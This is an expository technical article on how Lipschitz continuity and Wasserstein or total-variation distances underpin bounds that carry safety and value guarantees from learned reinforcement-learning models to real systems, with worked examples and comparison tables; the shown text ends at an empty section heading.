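# Lipschitz continuity assumptions behind guarantee-transfer bounds for learned models

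## Learned models, guarantees and the meaning of a Lipschitz constant

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number K such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most K times that distance. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. The condition is useful in proofs that extend a result from one point to nearby points.

Engineers can rarely prove directly that a robot will never hit anything, because nobody has exact equations for the robot and its surroundings. But they can learn a model from recorded data, prove the property for the model, and bound how far the model and the real robot can differ. Many such bounds assume Lipschitz continuity, which here means that nearby states must have nearby successors, similar rewards and similar long-run prospects.

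### Proving a property on a model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are fixed, and a reward for each state and action. The next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it specifies an action, or a probability for each action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$. The value function $V$ of a policy gives, for each starting state, the expected sum of these discounted rewards:

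$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Safety can also be expressed as a discounted value. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) choose the rewards so that the value of a state is the average of $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the step at which the system first enters a given set of states, counting zero if it never does. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this value approaches the probability of ever entering the set, but for smaller $\gamma$ the two can differ greatly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision that is certain to happen at step 100 has a value of only about 0.37, so a low discounted value does not rule out a certain but late failure.

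A learned model is an MDP whose transition rule and rewards are fitted to data. Its states can differ from those of the real system. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game Pong, where an image has 33,600 pixel values but the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play. An encoder, usually a neural network, maps the real state to a smaller one. A model that runs on the encoder's outputs is called a latent model.

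Verifying a property on the model means establishing, by proof or by an exhaustive algorithm, that the property holds there. An example is the property that the discounted probability of a collision under a given policy is at most 0.02. Model checkers do this automatically for models with finitely many states, and Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train a discrete latent model so that such tools can be applied to it. Extending the result from the model to the real system requires a value-difference bound, which is an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the gap between the policy's value in the model and its value in reality. The collision probability in the real system is then at most $0.02+\varepsilon$. This bound is useful if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but useless if $\varepsilon = 1$, because no probability exceeds 1.

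The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on where the model is accurate. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot in a warehouse that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive through it. A verifier that works only on the model will certify the route. A small average error over the corridor does not bound the error in the shortcut without a further assumption connecting the two.

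The same dependence affects a shield, which replaces a policy's proposed action when it could lead to a violation. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield is a set of allowed actions for each state, and any proposed action outside the set is replaced with an allowed one. Computing these sets requires a model. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), shields give hard safety in theory, but they often rely on a dynamics model, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor.

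When the model is learned from data, its errors carry over to the shield. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that shields built on single best estimates of the transition probabilities can violate safety in the real MDP. They instead estimate a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and build a shield that is safe for the worst case in that set.

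That remedy does not need a Lipschitz constant, but its shield computation requires a finite set of states or a finite abstraction of a larger one. When position, speed and angle vary continuously and no such abstraction is available, no amount of data can cover every state, so applying a measurement from a visited state to its neighbours needs a justification. The most common one is Lipschitz continuity.

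### The largest ratio of output distance to input distance

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ as

$$K(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{d_{\text{out}}(f(x),f(y))}{d_{\text{in}}(x,y)},$$

the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs. ("Sup" stands for the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever a maximum exists.) The function is Lipschitz if this number is finite. If it is below 1, the function is a contraction: it brings every pair of points closer together.

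For the straight line $f(x)=3x+2$ the ratio is 3 for every pair of points, so $K=3$.

A step function that is 0 for $x < 1$ and 1 for $x \ge 1$ is not Lipschitz. Between the points $1-h$ and $1$, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is $1/h$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks to 0.

The square root is not Lipschitz on $[0,1]$ either. Its slope between $0$ and $h$ is $\sqrt h/h = 1/\sqrt h$, which is 10 at $h=0.01$, 100 at $h=0.0001$, and grows without bound as $h$ approaches 0.

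The square root is continuous on the closed interval from 0 to 1, and its values there stay between 0 and 1, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope becomes infinite at zero. It appears in simple physics, where a ball dropped from height $h$ lands at a speed proportional to $\sqrt h$. The square root does satisfy a weaker condition, Hölder continuity, under which outputs differ by at most a constant times the input distance raised to some power between 0 and 1. For the square root, the constant is 1 and the power is one half. The resulting guarantee is less precise, since an input error of 0.0001 can become an output error of 0.01.

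For a differentiable function on the real line, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute slope. A function does not have to be differentiable to have one, and $|x|$ has a constant of 1 despite its kink at zero. The constant also depends on the set of inputs. The function $x^2$ has constant 2 on $[0,1]$ but no finite constant on the whole line, which is why results in this area often apply only to a bounded region of states.

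### Units and distances

The definition contains two distances, and changing either of them changes the constant. If a reward falls by 2 for every metre a robot strays from its path, its Lipschitz constant is 2 with distance in metres and 0.02 with distance in centimetres. The choice of unit doesn't affect the bounds as long as the model's error uses the same unit, because the bounds multiply the error by the constant. An error of 0.01 metres times 2 and an error of 1 centimetre times 0.02 both give 0.02.

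The choice of distance matters more when a state combines different kinds of quantity. Consider a body that coasts at constant velocity, observed every tenth of a second. Its next position is $x+0.1v$ and its next velocity is $v$. If the distance between two states is the larger of their position difference and their velocity difference, the Lipschitz constant of the step is 1.1, since two states that differ by 1 in each coordinate can end up 1.1 apart in position. For the same motion, multiplying the velocity difference by 0.1 before taking the larger raises the constant to 2, and multiplying it by 10 lowers the constant to 1.01. These figures follow from the formula for weighted distances that Davydov and Bullo (2024) give for linear maps in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*.

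The weighting with the smallest Lipschitz constant is sometimes the right choice, but a weighting can also enlarge the model's errors. Under the third convention, an error of 0.01 in predicted velocity counts as 0.1. A Lipschitz constant is therefore informative only when the distance is also given, and two published constants can be compared only if they refer to the same distance.

An extreme example is the 0–1 distance, under which any two different points are at distance 1 and each point is at distance 0 from itself. The step function above then has Lipschitz constant 1, and every bounded function is Lipschitz, with a constant equal to the difference between its largest and smallest values. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) shows that, under this distance, the optimal value function of an MDP with rewards between −1 and 1 always has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, which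 is 200 for $\gamma=0.99$. The calculation doesn't assume that the system is smooth. The Lipschitz assumption therefore adds no restriction beyond bounded rewards, but the model's error has to be measured in a more demanding way.

### Distances between probability distributions

Real systems and learned models are usually random, so comparing them means comparing probability distributions over next states. Most transfer bounds in the literature use one of two distances.

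The total variation distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes. It does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

The Wasserstein distance, or Kantorovich distance, between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn $P$ into $Q$. A coupling describes one way to move the mass. It is a joint distribution over start and end points whose marginals are $P$ and $Q$.

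An example from Asadi, Misra and Littman shows how total variation and Wasserstein distance differ. A system adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ with equal probability, and its model does the same with $c_2$. Both start at position 0, so the system lands at $c_1$ or $-c_1$ and the model at $c_2$ or $-c_2$. Unless the two numbers are equal, these outcomes never coincide, and total variation is 1 however close the numbers are. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$, because each half of the mass has to move that far. Asadi and colleagues also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and is infinite here unless the numbers are equal. Their original example starts from a uniform spread of states, in which case total variation reaches 1 only if the two resulting distributions do not overlap. Using a single starting state avoids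 that condition.

| Distance | $c_1=1$, $c_2=1.001$ | $c_1=1$, $c_2=5$ | What a value function must satisfy for the distance to limit the error in its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite | bounded |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | bounded |
| Wasserstein | 0.001 | 4 | Lipschitz |

Asadi and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein distance best matches the intuitive sense of a close model. That is hard to dispute for predicting positions, but less obvious for predicting events. If we put a threshold at 1.0005 in the first column of numbers, the system never crosses it and the model crosses it half the time, although the Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.001. Total variation distance would reflect this disagreement.

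The last column of the table rests on a theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which ties the Wasserstein distance to Lipschitz functions. Wild, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality*, explain it in terms of trade. Some commodity lies distributed as $P$, and customers want it distributed as $Q$. One figure of interest is the cheapest possible transport bill. Another comes from setting a price for the commodity at every location, with the restriction that prices at two places never differ by more than the distance between them, so that nobody can profit by paying the full cost of transport. Among all such price lists, take the one for which the goods gain the most in total worth by lying where the customers want them. The theorem states that this largest gain equals the cheapest bill:

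$$W(P,Q)=\sup_{K(f)\le 1}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\,\big|.$$

The dual form of the 1-Wasserstein distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over functions $f$ with Lipschitz constant at most 1. In the example of the two constants, $f(x)=|x|$ is such a function. Its average is $c_1$ under the system and $c_2$ under the model, so the difference is $|c_1-c_2|$, which equals the distance computed above.

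Dividing any Lipschitz function by its constant gives a function the theorem covers, and so for every $f$ with constant $K$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\,\big|\le K\cdot W(P,Q).$$

Bounds on value rely on this inequality with the value function as $f$, as in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026).

The theorem in this form applies to the Wasserstein distance that averages plain distances. Wild and colleagues show that the corresponding duality fails for variants that average squares or higher powers of the distance. A bound on one of these variants is still usable, because the plain Wasserstein distance is never larger than any of them.

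Total variation is also a Wasserstein distance, taken under the 0–1 distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that it equals the transport cost when every move costs 1, regardless of length. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 are then those whose values span a range of at most 1, and that the largest difference in averages comes from the indicator of an event, which equals 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. The difference in averages is therefore at most the range of $f$ times the total variation.

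One can limit the same error using total variation, which requires only that values be bounded, or Wasserstein distance, which requires that they be Lipschitz. Total variation is attractive for models with a modest number of discrete states, and Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use it there. They point out that the best Lipschitz constants of such a model can be computed in polynomial time. For continuous states and nearly deterministic motion, total variation is usually close to 1 and gives no useful bound.

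With a distance between distributions in hand, the constants that appear in transfer bounds have exact meanings. Write $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ for the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $d$ for the distance between states. Then for all states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and every action $a$,

$$W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\le K_P\,d(s_1,s_2),$$
$$|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|\le K_R\,d(s_1,s_2),\qquad |V(s_1)-V(s_2)|\le K_V\,d(s_1,s_2).$$

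$K_P$, $K_R$ and $K_V$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the value function. $K_\pi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the policy, as a function from states to actions. Gelada and colleagues state the first three Lipschitz conditions for the latent model, but the definitions apply equally to the real system.

$K_P$ exceeds 1 in ordinary situations. Asadi and colleagues describe robots on a grid with obstacles, where distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between cells. If two robots stand side by side and both try to move up, but an obstacle blocks one of them, the distance between them grows from 1 to 2.

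Two losses measure the model's error for a given state and action. The reward loss $L_R$ is the difference between the real reward and the model's reward. The transition loss $L_P$ is the Wasserstein distance between the encoded real next state and the model's predicted next state. Each loss can be taken as a maximum over all states and actions or as an average over those that a policy visits. In the warehouse example, an error on the rarely used shortcut barely changes the average but counts in full toward the maximum.

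### A cart and a wall

In a small example, a cart moves along a line, and its state is its position $x$. The cart fails if it touches a wall at position 1. At each step the policy chooses a displacement $a$, and in the simplest version the next position is $x+a$. A learned model predicts the next position to within 0.01 for every position and displacement.

The model uses the cart's position as its state, so the encoder is the identity map. Both the cart and the model are deterministic, so the Wasserstein distance between the cart's next position and the model's prediction is the ordinary distance between them. The maximal transition loss $L_P$ is therefore at most 0.01. The total variation distance is 1 wherever the prediction is wrong, however small the error.

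Two carts that start 0.2 apart stay 0.2 apart if both move by the same displacement, so $K_P=1$. If a policy always moves a cart from position $x$ halfway towards 0.8, the next position is $0.5x+0.4$, and the distance between two carts halves at every step. The closed-loop constant, which describes the dynamics and the policy together, is then 0.5, although the constant of the dynamics alone is 1.

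Suppose that $K_V=5$ for some policy in the model. The error in the average value of the next state is then at most $5\times 0.01=0.05$. Under the 0–1 distance, with rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound would be $200\times 1$, which is vacuous because two values in that MDP can never differ by more than 200. However, a constant such as 5 may not exist, because the failure indicator, equal to 1 at the wall and 0 elsewhere, jumps there.

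The 0.01 error bound alone is enough to answer some questions about the cart. If the model predicts 0.95, the real cart lies between 0.94 and 0.96 and has not touched the wall. If the model predicts 0.995, the real cart may be anywhere from 0.985 up to the wall, so we can't tell whether it has touched the wall. A shield that allows a displacement only when the predicted position is below 0.99 keeps the real cart off the wall for that step. If the model then predicts a second step from its own first prediction, it starts from a position that may already be off by 0.01, and how much of that error remains after the second step depends on the Lipschitz constant of the motion.

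## How a one-step model error becomes a bound on value

The cart's model can make an error of up to 0.01 at each of fifty steps, and the cart's motion can shrink or enlarge each error at every later step. A bound on value has to cover all the steps together. One derivation tracks the distance between the real and predicted states and converts it into a difference in reward at the end. Another starts from the value function and compares the model with the system over a single step.

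### Error over many steps

For a model that works on the real states, without an encoder, let $\Delta$ be the largest transition loss $L_P$ over all states and actions. Asadi and colleagues fix a sequence of actions and run it in both the system and the model from the same start. After $n$ steps, the state has distribution $\mu_n$ in the system and $\bar\mu_n$ in the model. They want to bound $\delta_n=W(\mu_n,\bar\mu_n)$.

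Their proof puts another distribution between these two. Start from $\mu_{n-1}$, the real distribution after $n-1$ steps, let the model make the last step, and call the result $\nu$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\delta_n\le W(\mu_n,\nu)+W(\nu,\bar\mu_n).$$

The distance $W(\mu_n,\nu)$ is at most $\Delta$, because both distributions come from the same starting states and differ only in whether the system or the model made the last step. In $W(\nu,\bar\mu_n)$ the model made the last step both times, but from starting distributions that lie $\delta_{n-1}$ apart. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the model's dynamics. If we pair up the mass of the two starting distributions in the cheapest way, any pair at distance $d$ has next-state distributions at most $Kd$ apart, so the step multiplies the whole distance by at most $K$. Hence $\delta_n\le K\delta_{n-1}+\Delta$, and since $\delta_0=0$,

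$$\delta_n\le\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

With $\Delta=0.01$ the bound takes these values:

| Steps | $K=0.9$ | $K=1$ | $K=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

For $K$ below 1, the error never exceeds $\Delta/(1-K)$, however long the model runs. At $K=1$ the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Raising $K$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the bound from $10\Delta$ to about $16\Delta$ at ten steps, and from $50\Delta$ to about $1{,}164\Delta$ at fifty.

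If the cart's displacements are fixed in advance, $K=1$, and a one-step model error of 0.01 can grow to 0.5 after 50 steps, half the distance from 0 to the wall. Under the policy that always moves halfway towards 0.8, the closed-loop constant is 0.5, so the error stays below $0.01/(1-0.5)=0.02$ at every step. If a rollout of the model under that policy never passes 0.98, the real cart never touches the wall.

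The same proof works if the real system, instead of the model, makes the last step from $\bar\mu_{n-1}$, and $K$ is then the Lipschitz constant of the real system. Both inequalities hold, so Asadi and colleagues use the smaller of the two constants. A neural network with a large Lipschitz constant therefore still predicts well over many steps if it approximates, to within $\Delta$, a real system with a small one. Using this result requires knowing a constant for the real system, whereas an engineer can compute an upper bound on the network's constant from its weights.

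For random systems, Asadi and colleagues treat each transition as a random draw from a set of deterministic functions, with probabilities that depend on the action but not on the state. They define $K$ as the largest Lipschitz constant among these functions. They prove that any finite MDP can be described this way, but $K$ depends on the description chosen. Suppose a system has two states at distance 1 and moves to either with probability one half, wherever it starts. Choosing between "stay" and "swap" with equal probability gives $K=1$, while choosing between "go to the first state" and "go to the second" with equal probability gives $K=0$. The constant $K_P$ avoids this ambiguity because it is defined by comparing the next-state distributions themselves, which here are identical from both states, so $K_P=0$. The derivation above also works with $K_P$.

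No better bound is possible without further information. Asadi and colleagues show this with a system that multiplies its state by $K$ and a model that multiplies by $K$ and adds $\Delta$. After $n$ steps the two differ by exactly $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$. This is the worst case, because the model's error has the same sign at every step. If errors of size 0.01 had independent random signs instead, then for $K=1$ their typical sum after 50 steps would be about 0.07 rather than 0.5. But a guarantee can't rely on random signs, because a learned model that overestimates a motor's force, for instance, errs in the same direction on every step that uses the motor.

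### From distance to reward

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the model uses the true reward. By duality, the average rewards of system and model at step $n$ then differ by at most $K_R\,\delta_n$. Discounting these differences and summing them over all steps gives the value bound of Asadi and colleagues:

$$|V(s)-\bar V(s)|\le K_R\sum_{n\ge 1}\gamma^n\delta_n\le\frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},$$

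where $\bar V$ is the value function in the model. They prove it for systems with a single action. This covers a fixed policy as well, provided that $K$ describes the dynamics and the policy together.

The sum converges only if $\gamma K<1$, because the distance $\delta_n$ can grow like $K^n$ while the discount shrinks like $\gamma^n$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ must be below about 1.01. The table shows the bound for $\Delta=0.01$, $K_R=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1. With these rewards, two values cannot differ by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the model.

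| $K$ | $\gamma=0.9$ (values differ by at most 10) | $\gamma=0.99$ (values differ by at most 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99 |
| 1.1 | 9 | no bound |

A model accurate to one part in a hundred gives almost no guarantee for a neutral system ($K=1$) over a horizon of a hundred steps.

The difference in values is still finite where the entry is missing. Rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1 at any step, so we can cap the reward difference in each term of the sum at 1. For $K=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the cap applies from step 26 and the total is about 84, which is barely better than 100.

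Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real control tasks can meet the condition $\gamma K<1$. In their example, a policy sets the acceleration of a moving body. The closed-loop constant is then 1 plus a term proportional to the time between decisions, so deciding often enough brings $\gamma K$ below 1. However, this argument holds the discount per step fixed, so the horizon in seconds shrinks as the steps get shorter. The coasting body observed every 0.1 seconds had a constant of 1.1. A ten-second horizon at that step length requires $\gamma=0.99$, which gives $\gamma K=1.089$. With the same horizon and a step of 0.01 seconds, the constant falls to 1.01 but $\gamma$ rises to 0.999, so $\gamma K$ is still about 1.009, and no shorter step brings it below 1.

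### The DeepMDP bound

Gelada and colleagues let the model have its own latent states, reached through an encoder $\phi$, and its own reward $\bar R$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. They bound the gap between $Q$ and the model's action value $\bar Q$. Let $B$ be the largest gap $|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)|$ over all states and actions, and let $L_R$ and $L_P$ be the largest reward and transition losses.

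Each action value consists of one reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The rewards differ by at most $L_R$. For the next states, add and subtract the average of $\bar V(\phi(s'))$, the value that the model assigns to the encoded real next state. The difference then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')-\bar V(\phi(s'))\big]}_{\text{same state, two value functions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\bar V(\phi(s'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\bar P}\big[\bar V(z')\big]}_{\text{one value function, two distributions}}$$

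Here $\bar P$ is the model's prediction of the next latent state $z'$. In the part with two value functions, the gap at each state is at most $B$, because a state's value is an average of its action values. The part with two distributions is the only place where the proof uses duality and the Lipschitz constant of the value function:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\bar V(\phi(s'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\bar P}\big[\bar V(z')\big]\Big|\le K_V\,L_P .$$

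Altogether $B\le L_R+\gamma B+\gamma K_V L_P$. If $B$ is finite, which bounded rewards ensure, we can solve for it:

$$\big|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This argument needs no separate terms for the errors of distant steps, because $K_V$ already accounts for them. If the model's dynamics satisfy $\gamma K_P<1$, then $K_V$ is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. Substituting that value for $K_V$, with $L_R=0$ and $L_P=\Delta$, gives the formula of Asadi and colleagues again. Their linear example therefore shows that this bound can also hold with equality.

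Stating the bound in terms of $K_V$ is useful because a value function can be smooth even where the dynamics are not. For example, if a policy earns the same reward everywhere, its value function is constant and $K_V=0$, so the transition error adds nothing to the bound, however quickly trajectories diverge.

Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise fitting models by maximum likelihood because it spends effort on every detail of the transitions, whether or not it affects value. Value-aware model learning instead penalises a model only for the errors it causes in the average of a value function. Since the value function is unknown before planning, the loss takes the worst case over a class of candidates. Asadi and colleagues prove that if the class consists of all functions with Lipschitz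 constant at most $K_V$, this loss is exactly $(K_V\,W)^2$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions. The term $K_V L_P$ is thus the exact worst case when only the value function's Lipschitz constant is known. It overstates the error whenever the actual function is flat in the direction in which the model errs.

For the cart with $K_V=5$, $L_P=0.01$, exact rewards and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $0.99\times5\times0.01/0.01=4.95$. If the value is a discounted collision probability, which lies between 0 and 1, this bound is useless. To certify $\varepsilon=0.01$, the model's largest error would have to be about 0.00002, roughly 500 times smaller than it is. Most of the looseness comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same model gives a bound of 0.45, which is informative but still too coarse for a safety claim.

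The bound also covers a policy optimised in the model. Gelada and colleagues show that the model's best policy, when run in the real system, falls short of the real system's best policy by at most twice the bound, where $K_V$ is now the constant of the model's optimal value function. The factor of two arises because the model's value estimate may be too low for the real system's best policy and too high for the model's best policy, each by as much as the bound.

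### Total variation and the simulation lemma

An older result, the simulation lemma, needs no Lipschitz constant. Asadi and colleagues attribute it to work by Kearns and Singh (2002) on MDPs with discrete states. Fan and Ramadge prove a version for continuous states. Let rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between the real and the predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real system. Then the expected discounted rewards in the system and the model differ by at most

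$$\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The total variation version of the bound follows from the DeepMDP proof by changing the one line that used duality. The difference between the averages of $\bar V$ under two next-state distributions is at most the range of $\bar V$ times the total variation distance between them. With rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, that range is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This replaces $K_V$, so the final bound has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator.

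The square is necessary. Suppose the real system stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model predicts a probability $\epsilon$ at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 0.99 and the actual difference in value is 0.98.

Fan and Ramadge caution that a DeepMDP-type bound is not necessarily better just because it contains $1-\gamma$ only once. The constant $K_V$ can itself be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, as it is when $K_P=1$.

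For a deterministic system, the simulation lemma gives an uninformative bound because total variation is 1 wherever the prediction is wrong. A model that is slightly wrong everywhere has $\epsilon=1$, the same as one that is wildly wrong everywhere. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the bound is then 9,900, although no two values can differ by more than 100.

Noise in the real system changes this. Suppose the cart's next position has Gaussian noise, which the model reproduces correctly, and only the model's mean is off by 0.01.

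| Standard deviation of the noise | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Even the 0.04 in the top row gives a bound of 395 for $\gamma=0.99$. The bound drops below the trivial limit of 100 only when the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.4, which is forty times the model's error.

Fan and Ramadge point out this mismatch in an influential study of learned models for robot control by Janner and colleagues (2019), who proved their guarantee in total variation for random transitions but ran their experiments in a simulator with deterministic ones.

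Wasserstein distance is only as informative as the distance between states on which it is based. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random ten-state processes, each with a random model, and compared the model's error with the resulting value error. When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error correlated strongly with the value error. With random rewards, it had no advantage over total variation or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

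### Largest error and average error

The strict form of the DeepMDP bound uses the largest losses over all states and actions, which nobody can measure on a large system because data from many regions is missing. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a second version with the same formula, in which $L_R$ and $L_P$ are averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run in the real system. The proof also needs the fact that if a state is drawn from this long-run distribution, its successor has the same distribution, so the average gap is the same at the next step.

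The conclusion is correspondingly weaker, because it bounds only the average gap in value over the visited states. Gelada and colleagues note that the model's values may be wrong in states that the policy rarely visits. To bound the gap in a particular state, they divide the average bound by the probability of visiting that state. If the average bound is 0.01 and the policy spends a thousandth of its time in some state, the gap there can be as large as 10. The warehouse shortcut is a rarely visited state, and a certificate about forklifts has to hold there.

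Averaging causes a further difficulty when the policy changes. Engineers collect data with one policy and then optimise another inside the model. Fan and Ramadge bound the difference between the real returns of two policies by

$$\epsilon_\pi\, r_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the average total variation distance between the actions they choose. For $\gamma=0.99$ the bracket equals 10,000, so with $r_{\max}=1$ a new policy that differs from the old one in one action out of a hundred already exhausts the whole range of values.

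Optimising a policy in a learned model drives it towards the model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a model that is 99 per cent accurate on average but wrong on one transition, which a trained policy can find and visit repeatedly because the error makes it look more rewarding than it is. The paper proposes training the model against the policy with the largest gap between its real and simulated value. In experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for the policy. The method is a compromise between the two kinds of loss, since it considers the worst policy in a given class but ignores states that no policy in the class would reach.

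Fan and Ramadge analyse another way to limit the damage, the branched rollout, in which the model makes short predictions that start from states the real system has actually visited. If the short rollouts have a discount factor $\beta$ smaller than $\gamma$, and the policy is the one that collected the data, their error bound is

$$r_{\max}\left(\frac{\beta\,\epsilon}{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-\beta}\right).$$

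With $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the bound is $9+10=19$, compared with 99 for full-length rollouts. The 10 remains even for a perfect model, because short rollouts do not visit states in quite the same proportions as long ones.

### Which side has to be Lipschitz

The DeepMDP proof compares the expected value of $\bar V$, the model's value function, under the two distributions. Gelada and colleagues stress that their bounds require only the learned model to be Lipschitz, so they hold even if the real system is discontinuous.

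The roughness of the real system then shows up in $L_P$. A model with a moderate Lipschitz constant cannot reproduce a jump, so its predictions are wrong near the jump, and more data does not fix this. The largest loss stays large, while the average loss depends on how often the policy goes near the jump. A steeper model can follow the jump more closely, but this tends to raise $K_V$. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that for strongly non-Lipschitz dynamics there may be no accurate model whose value function has a small constant. The guarantee depends on the product $K_V L_P$, so one small factor does not ensure a tight bound.

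One can also run the proof the other way round. Instead of adding and subtracting the model's value of the real next state, add and subtract the real system's value of the simulated next state. Duality then applies to the real value function, and the recursion follows simulated trajectories instead of real ones. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use a bound of this form to transfer robot policies from simulation to reality without any practice on the real robot. Their policy has to keep an expected discounted cost, such as a count of collisions, below a budget. They train it in many simulators with randomly varied physical parameters and prove that

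$$\text{real cost}\;\le\;\text{average simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma K_V}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average Wasserstein error},$$

where the Wasserstein error is an average over the states that the policy visits in simulation, and $K_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost value function in the real system.

| Result | Distance for the model's error | What has to be Lipschitz | Where the error counts |
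|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues, value bound | Wasserstein | Reward, and the dynamics of either model or system | All states |
| Gelada and colleagues, largest loss | Wasserstein | Value function in the model | All states |
| Gelada and colleagues, average loss | Wasserstein | Value function in the model | States visited in the real system |
| As and colleagues | Wasserstein | Cost value function in the real system | States visited in simulation |
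| Fan and Ramadge, simulation lemma | Total variation | Nothing, but rewards must be bounded | States visited in the real system |

The choice between the model's value function and the real one determines which quantities an engineer can obtain before deployment. If the bound uses the model's value function, the engineer can inspect the function that the Lipschitz constant describes, but needs trajectories from the real system to average the error. If it uses the real value function, the simulator can easily generate the trajectories, but the constant depends on a system that nobody has yet run. Both cases require real data because the Wasserstein error compares the model with reality.

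As and colleagues acknowledge that they know neither the constant nor the error in advance. Instead of using the product of the two, they add a penalty to the cost, equal to the variance of their simulators' predictions of the next state times a factor $\lambda$ that the engineer chooses. They prove that for a suitable $\lambda$, and if the mismatch between simulators and reality is bounded, the penalty is at least as large as the term it replaces, so a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality. On two real robotic platforms, policies trained this way satisfied their constraints when first deployed. The penalty works only if the simulators disagree where they are wrong. If they all omit the same physical effect, their predictions agree and the penalty is zero, even though the predictions are wrong.

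## When value functions are Lipschitz and when they are not

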